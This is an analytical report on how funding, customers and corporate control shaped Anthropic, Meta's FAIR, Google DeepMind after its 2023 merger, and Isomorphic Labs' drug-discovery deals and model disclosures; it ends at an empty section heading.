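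Even the lowest of those figures would make it very hard for Anthropic to go back to living without customers. Spread evenly, $450 billion would cost between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, and its share sale in November brought in about $79.4 billion more. Together these would cover the cloud payments for between three and five years, before any spending on salaries:

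runway = (131.7 + 79.4) ÷ 64 ≈ 3.3 years, or (131.7 + 79.4) ÷ 45 ≈ 4.7 years

The payments may start low and rise later, which would make the money last longer. But this runway is about as long as that of the imaginary lab with $3 billion described earlier, even though Anthropic has about 70 times as much money. Anthropic can afford the contracts only because it expects its sales to keep growing.

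Anthropic's founders have taken more care to protect the company from its shareholders. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the ordinary votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, which limits their influence as investors, but they also supply Anthropic with computing and could give their own AI products priority when they allocate it.

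The trust's majority on Anthropic's board is weaker than it looks. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust elects three directors and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders are likely to control must agree before that director can join or leave the board. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, pointed out that the trustees cannot make the company's everyday decisions and may not be able to remove a majority of the board if they disagree with it.

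This arrangement gives the founders strong decision rights against shareholders, but Anthropic still loses the income that pays for its computing if businesses prefer a competitor's model. The company warned investors that competitive pressure, the loss of senior staff or rapid growth might draw it away from its mission, newmoney reported. Companies list many risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that this is happening. The cloud contracts are better evidence of how much pressure it will face.

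Anthropic has turned away at least one large customer. It would not let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. In February 2026 President Trump said that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and the two sides are still in court over this. Losing this customer cost Anthropic money, but its other sales were growing so fast that it could afford the loss.

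Slowing down would be a harder test. Thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow the development of frontier models unless the rest of the industry does too. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and not to bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He could keep that promise about Anthropic's own models and still decline to slow down for the sake of the wider field. Shareholders cannot outvote him if he delays a model, but Anthropic would still have to pay its cloud bills in the meantime.

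It is also hard to tell how much customers have changed what Anthropic works on. Claude Code, its programming tool, has driven much of its growth. But Anthropic also uses its models to write its own code and do a growing share of its research, a loop that thezvi describes as the core of its business plan. Anthropic might have made coding a priority for its research even without customers.

### Meta's research lab

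Facebook set up its lab in December 2013, the month before Google bought DeepMind. It was first called Facebook AI Research and later Fundamental AI Research, both shortened to FAIR. Mark Zuckerberg hired Yann LeCun to run it. LeCun was a New York University professor who had pioneered the kind of neural network then used to recognise images. He has said his conditions were that he would stay in New York, keep his university post and publish the lab's research openly.

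Advertising paid for the lab, and for years Facebook asked little of it. FAIR created PyTorch, free software that most AI researchers now use to build neural networks. In 2022 it published a system for translating between 200 languages, and in 2023 one that could outline almost any object in a picture. The company didn't sell AI models, so, like AT&T before 1984, it lost little when other companies used its research. Openness also helped it recruit scientists who wanted to publish.

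Meta reorganized FAIR several times, which affected the lab's management more than its research. In 2018 LeCun gave up running the lab day to day and became chief AI scientist, and Jérôme Pesenti took charge of both FAIR and a team that applied AI to products. In 2022 Meta moved the lab into Reality Labs, its division for virtual-reality headsets.

In February 2023 FAIR published LLaMA, a group of language models that performed very well for their size and became the basis of many other developers' models. The decisive change came three days later, when Zuckerberg announced a new product group for generative AI, which brought together teams from across the company and took over the later Llama models. In 2024 Meta placed FAIR under its chief product officer to bring it closer to this group. Business Insider found that 11 of the first LLaMA paper's 14 authors had left by April 2025, several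 of them for the French start-up Mistral. Former employees told Fortune the same month that FAIR had lost out to the product group in competing for computing power. LeCun disagreed that the lab was dying and called the change a new beginning, focused on long-term research.

Llama 4 disappointed many developers when Meta released it in April 2025, and Zuckerberg reorganised the company's AI work again. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. FAIR became one of the division's four parts. Wang told staff he wanted FAIR's ideas to feed into the large models that another part, TBD Lab, was training. In October he cut about 600 jobs from the division, including some at FAIR, but spared TBD Lab. In November LeCun announced he was leaving to start a company.

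LeCun's departure reflected a scientific disagreement as well as Meta's turn to products. He had argued for years that language models would never reach human-level intelligence, and wanted to build systems that learn how the physical world works, while Zuckerberg was investing billions in language models. A company with no products might also have withdrawn support from a chief scientist who thought its main approach was mistaken.

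### Two ways to lose protection

OpenAI and Anthropic turned to customers because they needed money for computing. OpenAI estimated in 2017 that it would need billions of dollars, three years before it had anything to sell and before there was much demand for language models. In terms of the extended version of Aghion and colleagues' model, computing had come to cost more than donors would pay, however much OpenAI's researchers valued their freedom. Anthropic faced the same cost a few years later, when investors could already see that people would buy chatbots.

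Meta had plenty of money when it cut jobs at FAIR. Its revenue was about $200 billion in 2025, almost all from advertising, and it had bought its stake in Scale AI four months before the cuts. But FAIR had lost its claim on that money. After ChatGPT made language models look valuable, Zuckerberg began to direct the work more closely, as the model predicts.

FAIR kept most of its freedom for about nine years, much the same as DeepMind. Both periods ended in early 2023 for largely the same reason, so they are closer to one observation than two, and a weak basis for a rule of thumb about labs with rich parent companies. If a popular chatbot had appeared in 2019, both labs might have had only five or six years.

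OpenAI and FAIR would also have needed different remedies. OpenAI needed a patron that could provide billions of dollars without asking for a licence to sell the results, and none had appeared. FAIR needed a guaranteed budget or a contract that Zuckerberg could not change. LeCun had Zuckerberg's trust and permission to publish, but once that trust weakened, the strongest response available to him was to resign.

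## Google DeepMind after the 2023 merger

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Google declared a "code red", an internal emergency, because executives feared that people would take their questions to a chatbot instead of Google's search engine. The company hurried out a chatbot called Bard, which a team outside DeepMind had built. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual mistake, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in one day in February 2023. On 20 April Sundar Pichai announced that DeepMind and Google Brain would become one unit, Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive.

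### Why Google merged its laboratories

Pichai said that one team with all of Google's computing behind it would make much faster progress (Alba and Love, 2023). In his note to staff, *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023), Hassabis justified the merger by the speed of AI research and the importance of AGI. He has since given a more practical reason, saying in an interview that Fortune (2026) described that even Google lacked the computing for two separate attempts to build one of the world's most capable models.

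Chips were scarce, but Google had let DeepMind and its own research division train giant models separately before ChatGPT. It pooled their resources only when a competitor threatened search, so that threat probably explains the timing of the merger.

Executives from both laboratories led the new unit, and Google formed a scientific board to oversee its research, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023). The unit's main task was Gemini, a family of models that Google could put into all its products. Google released the first version that December.

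Hassabis had spent years trying to take DeepMind out of Google. After the merger, he ran most of Google's AI research, with far more computing and staff than before, and had to deliver models that the company's main business might depend on.

### Changes in decision rights

| Date | Change | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | DeepMind and Google Brain merge | Hassabis directs both laboratories and becomes responsible for Gemini |
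| October 2024 | The Gemini app team joins the unit | Hassabis also runs a consumer product |
| June 2025 | Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's technology chief, also becomes Google's chief AI architect | He reports to Hassabis in one job and to Pichai in the other |
| August 2026 | Hassabis becomes chair and Kavukcuoglu takes over the unit | The same person runs the research and brings it into Google's products |

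According to AI News (2024), Pichai expected that moving the Gemini app (formerly Bard) team into Google DeepMind would improve feedback loops, bring new models to the app faster and make post-training, the refinement of a model after it has learned to predict text, more efficient. When the app and model teams have the same boss, users' reactions can influence the next version sooner. DeepMind had improved Google's products before, but another team had always been responsible for their sales.

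Kavukcuoglu joined DeepMind in 2012 and led the work on WaveNet. In June 2025 he moved from London to California to speed up the use of the lab's models in Google's products, according to a Pichai memo seen by Reuters. His second job gave him a say over computing power. Acento's *Salto en capacidades de IA se debe al autodesarrollo*, a Spanish translation of a Financial Times interview from November 2026, describes him settling disputes between Google's teams over scarce resources, especially the company's own AI chips. Kavukcuoglu said that competition for chips and budgets was inevitable but not a zero-sum game. He may be right over several years, since a successful product can pay for more chips, but in any given month a chip answering users' questions can't also run an experiment.

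In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff about the August 2026 changes. Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini, the lab's longer-term research, and the app and developer teams. Hassabis would advise him, act as Alphabet's chief scientist and keep running Isomorphic Labs. Google did not appoint a new chief executive for the lab.

*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites three DeepMind engineers who said power was moving to Google's headquarters in Mountain View. One called the change a small step in a gradual trend. A Google spokesperson denied this and said the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Hassabis and many senior staff stayed in London, but the lab's new head works in Mountain View and is also responsible for Google's products, so he has less reason than Hassabis had to defend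 research with no use in products.

The lab also lost the protection from military work that Hassabis had described in 2015. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Hassabis co-signed the blog post that explained the change. In April 2026 Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon run Gemini on its classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Over 580 Google employees, including senior researchers at the lab, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider.

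Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at the lab, resigned over the deal. London staff began a union campaign in May. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. If the founders ever had an enforceable contract on military use, nobody is known to have invoked it. Researchers could still object through a letter, a union or resignation, but the letter did not stop the deal.

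### Delays to strategically useful papers

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, relying on seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The lab had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication, according to the passages in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher said they could not imagine the lab publishing the transformer papers now.

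Hassabis has estimated that the public gets to use AI about three to six months after the labs have it. A six-month embargo is therefore long enough for Google to put an idea into a product before competitors can read about it, as one would expect from Arora and colleagues' work on rivals' use of research.

According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also said that the lab had held back papers that showed Google's models performing badly, and others that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. This is more worrying than the embargo because a delayed technique still becomes public, while outsiders may never learn about a flaw the lab doesn't publish. DeepMind said that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research.

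The lab might have become more secretive even without the merger. In March 2023, a month before it, OpenAI had released GPT-4 without revealing the model's size or training method, and DeepMind's leaders had already debated whether to publish Chinchilla. But the embargo covers the research most useful for Gemini, and papers on biology and weather continued to appear in scientific journals.

### Research that continued

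The lab announced or published these projects after the merger. The list is a selection, not a count of its output.

| Date | Project | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GraphCast | Weather | Beat a leading conventional ten-day forecast on about 90% of measures |
| December 2023 | Gemini | General model | Became the basis of Google's chatbot and other products |
| May 2024 | AlphaFold 3 | Science | Predicted how proteins fit together with DNA and drug-like molecules |
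| May 2024 | Veo | Media | Generated video from written descriptions |
| July 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Mathematics | Reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| December 2024 | GenCast | Weather | Beat a leading system for estimating the range of possible weather on 97% of measures |
| May 2025 | AlphaEvolve | Programming and science | Found new algorithms and made Google's computing more efficient |
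| June 2025 | AlphaGenome | Science | Predicted the effects of small changes in DNA |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 and Antigravity | General model and coding agent | Briefly gave Google the top-rated model |

Some of this work began before the merger. DeepMind had shared a draft of the GraphCast paper in December 2022, so its publication a year later is weak evidence of the merged lab's priorities. AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve are better evidence.

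AlphaProof writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Few proofs exist in Lean, so DeepMind fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million problems into it from ordinary mathematical language. AlphaProof then searched for proofs using the method behind AlphaZero, and DeepMind trained it on each proof Lean confirmed so that it could solve harder problems. With AlphaGeometry 2, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later a version of Gemini reached the gold standard with 35 points, working in ordinary language and within the time limit.

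The first system depended on a product model, and a later product model did the same work better. This kind of research no longer fits very well into DeepMind's old separation between scientific systems, such as AlphaFold, and Google products.

AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to write new versions of a computer program, scores each one automatically and has Gemini improve the best. It found a way to multiply certain 4-by-4 grids of numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. It also improved the software that assigns work to Google's data centres, which freed about 0.7% of their computing capacity, and cut Gemini's training time by about 1%. A commercial lab has good reasons to fund research that lowers its computing bill, so AlphaGenome is better evidence that Google DeepMind still had room for science without an obvious buyer.

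The safety researchers also continued their work. In 2024 they published Gemma Scope, a free set of tools for studying which concepts a language model uses as it works. They built it for Gemma, the family of small models that Google gives away to attract developers, so in this case a commercial project gave the safety team and outside researchers models to study.

### Products, and a mistake about coding

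Google DeepMind's commercial work grew much faster. The Gemini app had about 750 million monthly users at the end of 2025 and more than 950 million by August 2026. The lab also released models that make pictures, music and video, as well as Antigravity, a tool in which AI agents write and test software.

In November 2025 Gemini 3 beat its rivals on many tests, and OpenAI declared a "code red" of its own. Google then promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026, but missed that date and another in July. According to the testing company Artificial Analysis, by August Google's strongest available model ranked behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs. Three engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritize coding.

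One of the engineers told Nolan that in the summer of 2025 Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while competitors concentrated on coding and agents. This closely resembles Christensen and Bower's account of the disk-drive makers, whose largest customers led them to neglect technologies that suited other buyers. The engineers are anonymous and may have had quarrels with management, but Google acknowledged that it needed to improve at coding.

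Closer contact with customers helps a lab only if they want what will matter next. DeepMind fell behind twice, and only the first time was it short of customers. Before 2022 it had none to show it the demand for language models. In 2025 it had hundreds of millions, and Google's fear of losing them apparently distracted it from programmers, even though the lab had relevant expertise from building AlphaCode three years earlier.

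### Before and after, and who left

The merger can't cleanly show how insulation from commercial demand affected DeepMind, because ChatGPT changed every major lab at the same time. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all put more effort into products in early 2023. Google Brain's researchers had also always worked more closely with product teams than DeepMind's had, so the combined lab's output would have looked more commercial even if nobody had changed projects.

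The British accounts are no better as a test. DeepMind Technologies reported revenue of about £1.53 billion for 2023, roughly 40% more than in 2022, and an operating profit of about £136 million. Its expenses were therefore about £1.39 billion, and its fee to other Alphabet companies exceeded them by about 10%, much as in the previous two years. Because the fee depends on the company's costs, the revenue doesn't show how much Gemini earned. The accounts also leave out whatever the merged unit spent through Google's American companies.

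Changes in what the same people worked on are more useful evidence. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 13 of the 29 AlphaFold 2 authors counted by the data company Zeki Data had left by August 2026. The Financial Times had reported a month earlier that the lab had reassigned most of the paper's authors in the past year. Some moved to Gemini projects, and others to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs. A team that has finished its main job often splits up, and several of the new jobs were scientific, so this is only moderate evidence of a turn towards products.

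Zeki's count of arrivals and departures is more striking. In the second quarter of 2023 the lab hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. Over the preceding twelve months, 19.2% of those who left specialised in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. Zeki called this a net loss, but the percentages alone don't show one. If 200 people joined for every 100 who left, the lab would have gained about 31 such specialists and lost 19:

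change = (200 × 0.156) − (100 × 0.192) = 31.2 − 19.2 = +12

The lab was probably still gaining language specialists, though they made up a smaller share of its hires than of its departures. It was also gaining ground in robotics and in machine learning for science, so Google does not appear to have abandoned everything except Gemini.

A former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Some of those who left set up research companies. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to start one with three colleagues, and Google agreed to invest in it. But three-fifths of those who had left in the previous year went to companies with a lot of commercial work of their own: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. This suggests that lost freedom was not the main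 reason for leaving. Current and former staff also mentioned exhaustion, frustration at being behind and the chance to own shares in companies that were about to go public.

### What Hassabis has said about products

In 2025 Hassabis told The Guardian that, if he had had his way, he would have left AI in the lab for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold". When the journalist Cleo Abram asked him about this in an April 2026 interview, he said he would have liked the world's best scientists to take the last steps towards AGI together, in something like CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and to understand each step before taking the next. He said this might have taken a decade or two longer, but that specialised systems like AlphaFold could have produced new medicines, materials and sources of energy in the meantime.

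He blamed the change of plan partly on a scientific surprise. Researchers had expected language to need at least one more breakthrough, but transformers and some reinforcement learning were enough. OpenAI then made them available to the public, and he said everyone was now in a "ferocious commercial pressure race".

Hassabis also said the race has benefits, because it speeds up progress, lets ordinary people try nearly the best AI available, and allows society to adjust in stages. He added that a lab can't fully understand its systems until millions of people have tested them, however good its own checks are. This is a serious objection to his preferred plan, since scientists working in private would not have had millions of testers. A long private programme might have managed with narrow releases, as AlphaFold did, but a chatbot has a much wider range of possible uses to check.

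Hassabis's regret is more credible because he had urged caution before ChatGPT appeared. But he also competed willingly. His biographer, Mallaby, told Axios in *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) that people had underestimated Hassabis's competitive background, which included making commercial video games, and that he and Google had "counterpunched so effectively" with Gemini. In his August 2026 note to staff, Hassabis praised the Gemini app for reaching 950 million users and called the lab "the AI engine room of Google". He said he was giving up daily management to concentrate on the larger questions about AGI and on medicine.

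In June, Hassabis told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that AI labs risked a "race to the bottom" and called for smart regulation that could keep pace. By October he seemed more doubtful about laws. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal interview, reports him arguing that governments would almost certainly get the rules wrong if they regulated technology that nobody yet fully understood. The two positions would be consistent if he supports rules that adapt quickly but opposes the bills under discussion. He also now expected AGI within two or three years, which would leave no time for his slower plan.

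### Gemini 4 and the cost of catching up

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that Google had shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, at first with restricted access, and three more versions, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, followed by the end of November. The Financial Times reported that they were challenging Anthropic's models at the top of the standard rankings. In August the research firm SemiAnalysis had put Google's chance of returning to the frontier at zero. Gemini researchers had kept that report on their desks as motivation and now demanded a retraction.

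This recovery does not show that the August reorganisation worked. Kavukcuoglu said the lab had identified the necessary investments six or seven months before the interview, which would have been in April or May, while Hassabis was still chief executive. Kavukcuoglu also credited AI systems that help develop their successors.

Kavukcuoglu was most excited about Neon, a mid-range model that balances price and performance. It had set daily records for use in both Antigravity and the Gemini app, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. He still called AGI the lab's guiding ambition, but customers care about Neon's balance of price and performance. He also acknowledged that frontier language models were no longer at the centre of Hassabis's work.

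Google's finances had also changed. Search profits had once easily covered DeepMind's losses of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Alphabet planned to spend about $205 billion on AI in 2026 and was using up cash quickly, while investors feared that chatbots were taking business from search without replacing the lost income. In October Alphabet's market value fell by half a trillion dollars in one day after investors objected to its spending plans.

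## Isomorphic Labs and the move from open science to drug contracts, 2021–2026

In November 2021, seven months after Google ended DeepMind's hopes of independence, Alphabet announced Isomorphic Labs, a new company that would design drugs using the methods behind AlphaFold. Isomorphic received much of what Alphabet had refused DeepMind, including status as a separate company under Alphabet and, later, outside shareholders. Hassabis ran both companies and intended Isomorphic to have customers from the start.

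### Why drug discovery got its own company

Hassabis called Isomorphic Labs a "commercial venture" in its founding statement (2021) and said it would bring "dedicated focus and resources" to the work. Knowing a protein's shape is only an early step in making a drug. Chemists must then find a molecule that sticks to the protein, check that it is safe and reaches the right part of the body, and test it in animals and people. DeepMind employed few people who could do this. Hassabis also wanted to work with drug companies, which keep their targets secret and probably prefer to share them with a specialist.

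Alphabet had less reason to hold on to Isomorphic than to DeepMind. As a drug designer, Isomorphic could expect many customers outside Google, unlike DeepMind, and Google's search engine did not depend on its work. It was also Alphabet's third major life-sciences company, after Verily and Calico, according to Kahn (2021) in *DeepMind spins out new Alphabet company focused on drug discovery*.

Isomorphic had no outside investors until March 2025, according to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*. Hassabis has always been its chief executive. Max Jaderberg, a former DeepMind researcher, became president in January 2026. Isomorphic developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind and also benefits from Google's chips. Hassabis said being close to Google's cloud platform gave Isomorphic "very secure compute pipelines", according to NDTV's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Raises $5 Billion In Sequoia-Led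 Funding Round*.

### What the drug companies pay

A drug company that hires an outside designer usually pays a modest sum at signing, more if the work passes agreed stages called milestones, and then a share of any sales. Isomorphic Labs (2024) announced its first such agreement, with Eli Lilly, in January 2024. The Novartis terms in the table come from *Isomorphic Labs Announces Strategic Multi-Target Research Collaboration with Novartis* (2024), a notice from Goodwin, the law firm that advised on the deal.

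| Partner | Date | Paid at signing | Conditional payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly | January 2024 | $45 million | Up to $1.7 billion |
| Novartis | January 2024 | $37.5 million, plus some research costs | Up to $1.2 billion, plus royalties on sales |
| Novartis, extension | February 2025 | Same terms as before | Same terms, for up to three more programmes |
| Johnson & Johnson | January 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

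Isomorphic said its first two agreements, with Lilly and Novartis, could be worth nearly $3 billion. The two companies agreed to pay $82.5 million at signing, less than 3% of that. The rest depends on molecules, most of which did not exist when the companies signed.

The Novartis deal shows how far a deal's likely income can fall below its headline value. It covers three targets, so this example assumes each could earn a third of the $1.2 billion, or $400 million. The payments and chances below are invented, though drug developers generally expect only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials to win approval. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

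| Stage | Payment | Chance of reaching it | Expected income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a drug candidate | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| Starting human trials | 20 | 30% | 6.0 |
| Starting late-stage trials | 70 | 5% | 3.5 |
| Approval and sales targets | 300 | 3% | 9.0 |
| Total | 400 | | 23.5 |

On these assumptions, the three targets together would bring in about $70 million on average, or 6% of the advertised maximum. If every chance were twice as high, they would bring in 12%, and much of the money would take about a decade to arrive. Royalties would add to this only if a drug reached the market.

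Isomorphic reported no revenue for 2023, a loss of £60 million and research costs of £49 million, according to Sifted's *DeepMind AI drug discovery spinout Isomorphic Labs quadruples R&D spend* (2024). In August 2024 it received £182 million from its immediate holding company, which Alphabet owned. Its net assets rose from about £12 million to £123 million during 2024, according to Endole, a company-data site. If the £182 million was the only new capital that year, Isomorphic lost roughly £70 million. The two signing payments would have covered about one year of such losses.

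### Investors supply most of the money

Outside investors then replaced Alphabet as the most visible source of funds, although Alphabet kept investing. Thrive Capital led a $600 million round in March 2025 and a $2.1 billion round in May 2026. In November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced another $5 billion from a group led by Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital. Its other backers include Singapore's state investor Temasek, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and the British government's Sovereign AI Fund. The three rounds raised $7.7 billion, more than 90 times the signing payments from Lilly and Novartis.

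Investors put in the last $5 billion during a sell-off of technology stocks. Jensen (2026), in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, notes that Isomorphic's two rounds were the largest cash infusions in biotechnology that year. Isomorphic would not disclose its valuation, but Bloomberg had reported about $50 billion. At that valuation the new shares would come to about a tenth of the company, and Alphabet bought some of them, so the round alone would not have threatened Alphabet's control.

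This money should last Isomorphic far longer than the three years described earlier for the imaginary lab. If Isomorphic spent $500 million a year more than it earned, several times its last reported loss, the two rounds of 2026 would last about 14 years. It probably plans to spend much faster, since Hassabis wants a platform that can produce "hundreds of drugs a year", and late-stage trials of a single drug can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

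### AlphaFold 3 and the dispute over its code

AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic announced in May 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs taken as pills. Fortune (2024) reported that Hassabis called these predictions "incredibly important for drug discovery".

The program's last step is a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators. The developers train it by shifting the atoms of known structures by random amounts and having it put them back. To make a prediction, the program starts with every atom in a random position and repeatedly corrects the positions, using what it has computed from the sequences. It needs no separate geometric rules for each kind of molecule because it places individual atoms directly.

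The paper in *Nature* reported a test of AlphaFold 3 on 428 structures of proteins bound to small molecules. A prediction counted as correct if the molecule was within an average of 2 ångströms of its true position. AlphaFold 3 was correct in about 76% of cases. Vina, a standard program that starts from the protein's measured shape, was correct in about 52%, and RoseTTAFold All-Atom, an AI system from David Baker's group that also had to predict the protein's shape, in about 42%. AlphaFold 3 also roughly doubled an earlier AlphaFold version's success rate with antibodies. But about 4% of the small molecules it predicted were the wrong mirror image, and it sometimes predicted orderly shapes for parts of proteins that have none.

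Scientists could not reproduce these results because the paper described the method in pseudocode, without the working program or the trained network. DeepMind instead offered a free website, which at first allowed ten predictions a day for non-commercial use. The site offered only a short list of small molecules, so users could not test a new drug on it.

More than 1,000 people signed a letter protesting that *Nature* had published the paper without its code, which the journal's rules normally require authors to share. Roland Dunbrack, a structural biologist who reviewed the paper and later helped write the letter, had asked for the code and not received it. *Nature*'s editors replied that private companies do much of the world's research and that the journal wanted to publish peer-reviewed work from them.

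Pushmeet Kohli, who led DeepMind's science research, told *Nature* that the lab had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery. This is unusually direct evidence that commercial interests restricted a scientific release. Google also said it had consulted more than 50 specialists, partly about biological misuse. That concern might justify keeping the network off the open internet, but it doesn't explain why academics could later get it and drug companies could not.

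Within days of publishing the AlphaFold 3 paper, DeepMind promised to release the code for academic use within six months, and it did so in November 2024. Researchers had to apply for the trained network and agree not to use it commercially. DeepMind had placed far fewer restrictions on AlphaFold 2, releasing the code with the paper in July 2021 and allowing anyone to use the trained network commercially from January 2022.

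When Isomorphic was founded, Kahn suggested that academics might worry about losing access to later breakthroughs. The worry was justified, but founding the company did not by itself end openness, since DeepMind relaxed AlphaFold 2's terms two months after announcing Isomorphic. DeepMind probably restricted AlphaFold 3 because it could model drug-like molecules, which Isomorphic had by then contracted to design for Lilly and Novartis.

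The AlphaFold 3 paper was published without the code, but it explained the method, so other groups could rebuild the program and Isomorphic soon lost much of its lead. An American start-up, Chai Discovery, released a model with similar accuracy on small molecules in September 2024. By early 2026 several imitators had come close to matching AlphaFold 3, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*.

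### A drug design engine that outsiders cannot test

Isomorphic disclosed much less about its next system. On 10 February 2026 it published a 27-page report on its Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), a set of models for the company's own chemists and partners. The report included results but little about how the models worked, and Jaderberg told *Nature* that the company did not plan to say more.

IsoDDE's most impressive result was on unfamiliar molecules. A program may do well on a test simply because the test resembles its training data, so a benchmark called Runs N' Poses groups its test structures by how similar they are to examples a model could have learned from. On the least similar group, IsoDDE was right 50% of the time and AlphaFold 3 23%, Endpoints News reported. For antibodies, Isomorphic Labs (2026) claimed 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as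 many as Boltz-2, a free model that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped develop. The second ratio is less meaningful than it looks, because Boltz-2 must have done very badly. By the same figures, AlphaFold 3 also made more than eight times as many high-quality predictions as Boltz-2.

IsoDDE also estimates how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, which matters because a weakly bound drug may do nothing at a safe dose. Chemists express this as an energy:

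ΔG = RT × ln(K)

At room temperature, an error of one kilocalorie per mole in a drug's binding energy changes K, the concentration at which half of the protein molecules have the drug attached, by a factor of about five. The best physics simulations make errors of roughly this size, take a lot of computing and need a measured structure to start from. Isomorphic reported that IsoDDE could match or beat them without a measured structure.

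In another demonstration, Isomorphic gave IsoDDE only the amino-acid sequence of cereblon, a protein that drugs such as thalidomide attach to. IsoDDE found the known binding site and a second one that scientists had only recently discovered by experiment. Because Isomorphic already knew the answer, the result is weaker evidence than predicting a site and then confirming it in a laboratory.

Outsiders were impressed but could not check much of the work. Mohammed AlQuaraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who is building open versions of AlphaFold, compared the advance to an AlphaFold 4 but said "we know nothing of the details". Pat Walters, a veteran of computational drug research, told Endpoints News that the report did not explain how Isomorphic had separated its training data from its test data. If the two overlapped, the binding results could partly reflect memorization.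 Ramy Farid, who runs the rival physics-software company Schrödinger, said the missing detail could easily lead people to wrong conclusions, a concern similar to that of Walters, who has no competing product.

Private data may also explain part of the gain. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, pointed out that Isomorphic had tried to obtain drug companies' unpublished structures. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2 and runs a competing start-up, doubted that such data were essential, because his team was still making gains with public data.

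*STORM* (2026), a paper on a different way of predicting binding, left IsoDDE out of its comparisons. The report on IsoDDE gives a cutoff date for the training data but does not describe its contents, so *STORM* concluded that any advantage might only reflect better data. If the company applied the cutoff properly, it kept newer test structures out of training, but the training data could still include private measurements of very similar molecules made before that date.

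Five months later, *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) presented OpenDDE, an open model that it claims matches IsoDDE's accuracy in predicting structures. OpenDDE's developers released the program, the trained network and the tests. Their claim is stronger than their evidence, because the paper also reports that OpenDDE narrowed the gap to IsoDDE on antibodies without closing it. The developers couldn't run IsoDDE, so they had to compare OpenDDE with Isomorphic's published figures. OpenDDE also does not yet estimate binding strength. Even so, it suggests that Isomorphic's lead in predicting structures may again prove short.

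Isomorphic's partners are best able to judge its designs because they can make the molecules and test them. Novartis extended its agreement after a year, which is some evidence that it was satisfied with the work, though the extension may have cost little until the new programmes reached milestones.

### The first trials are late

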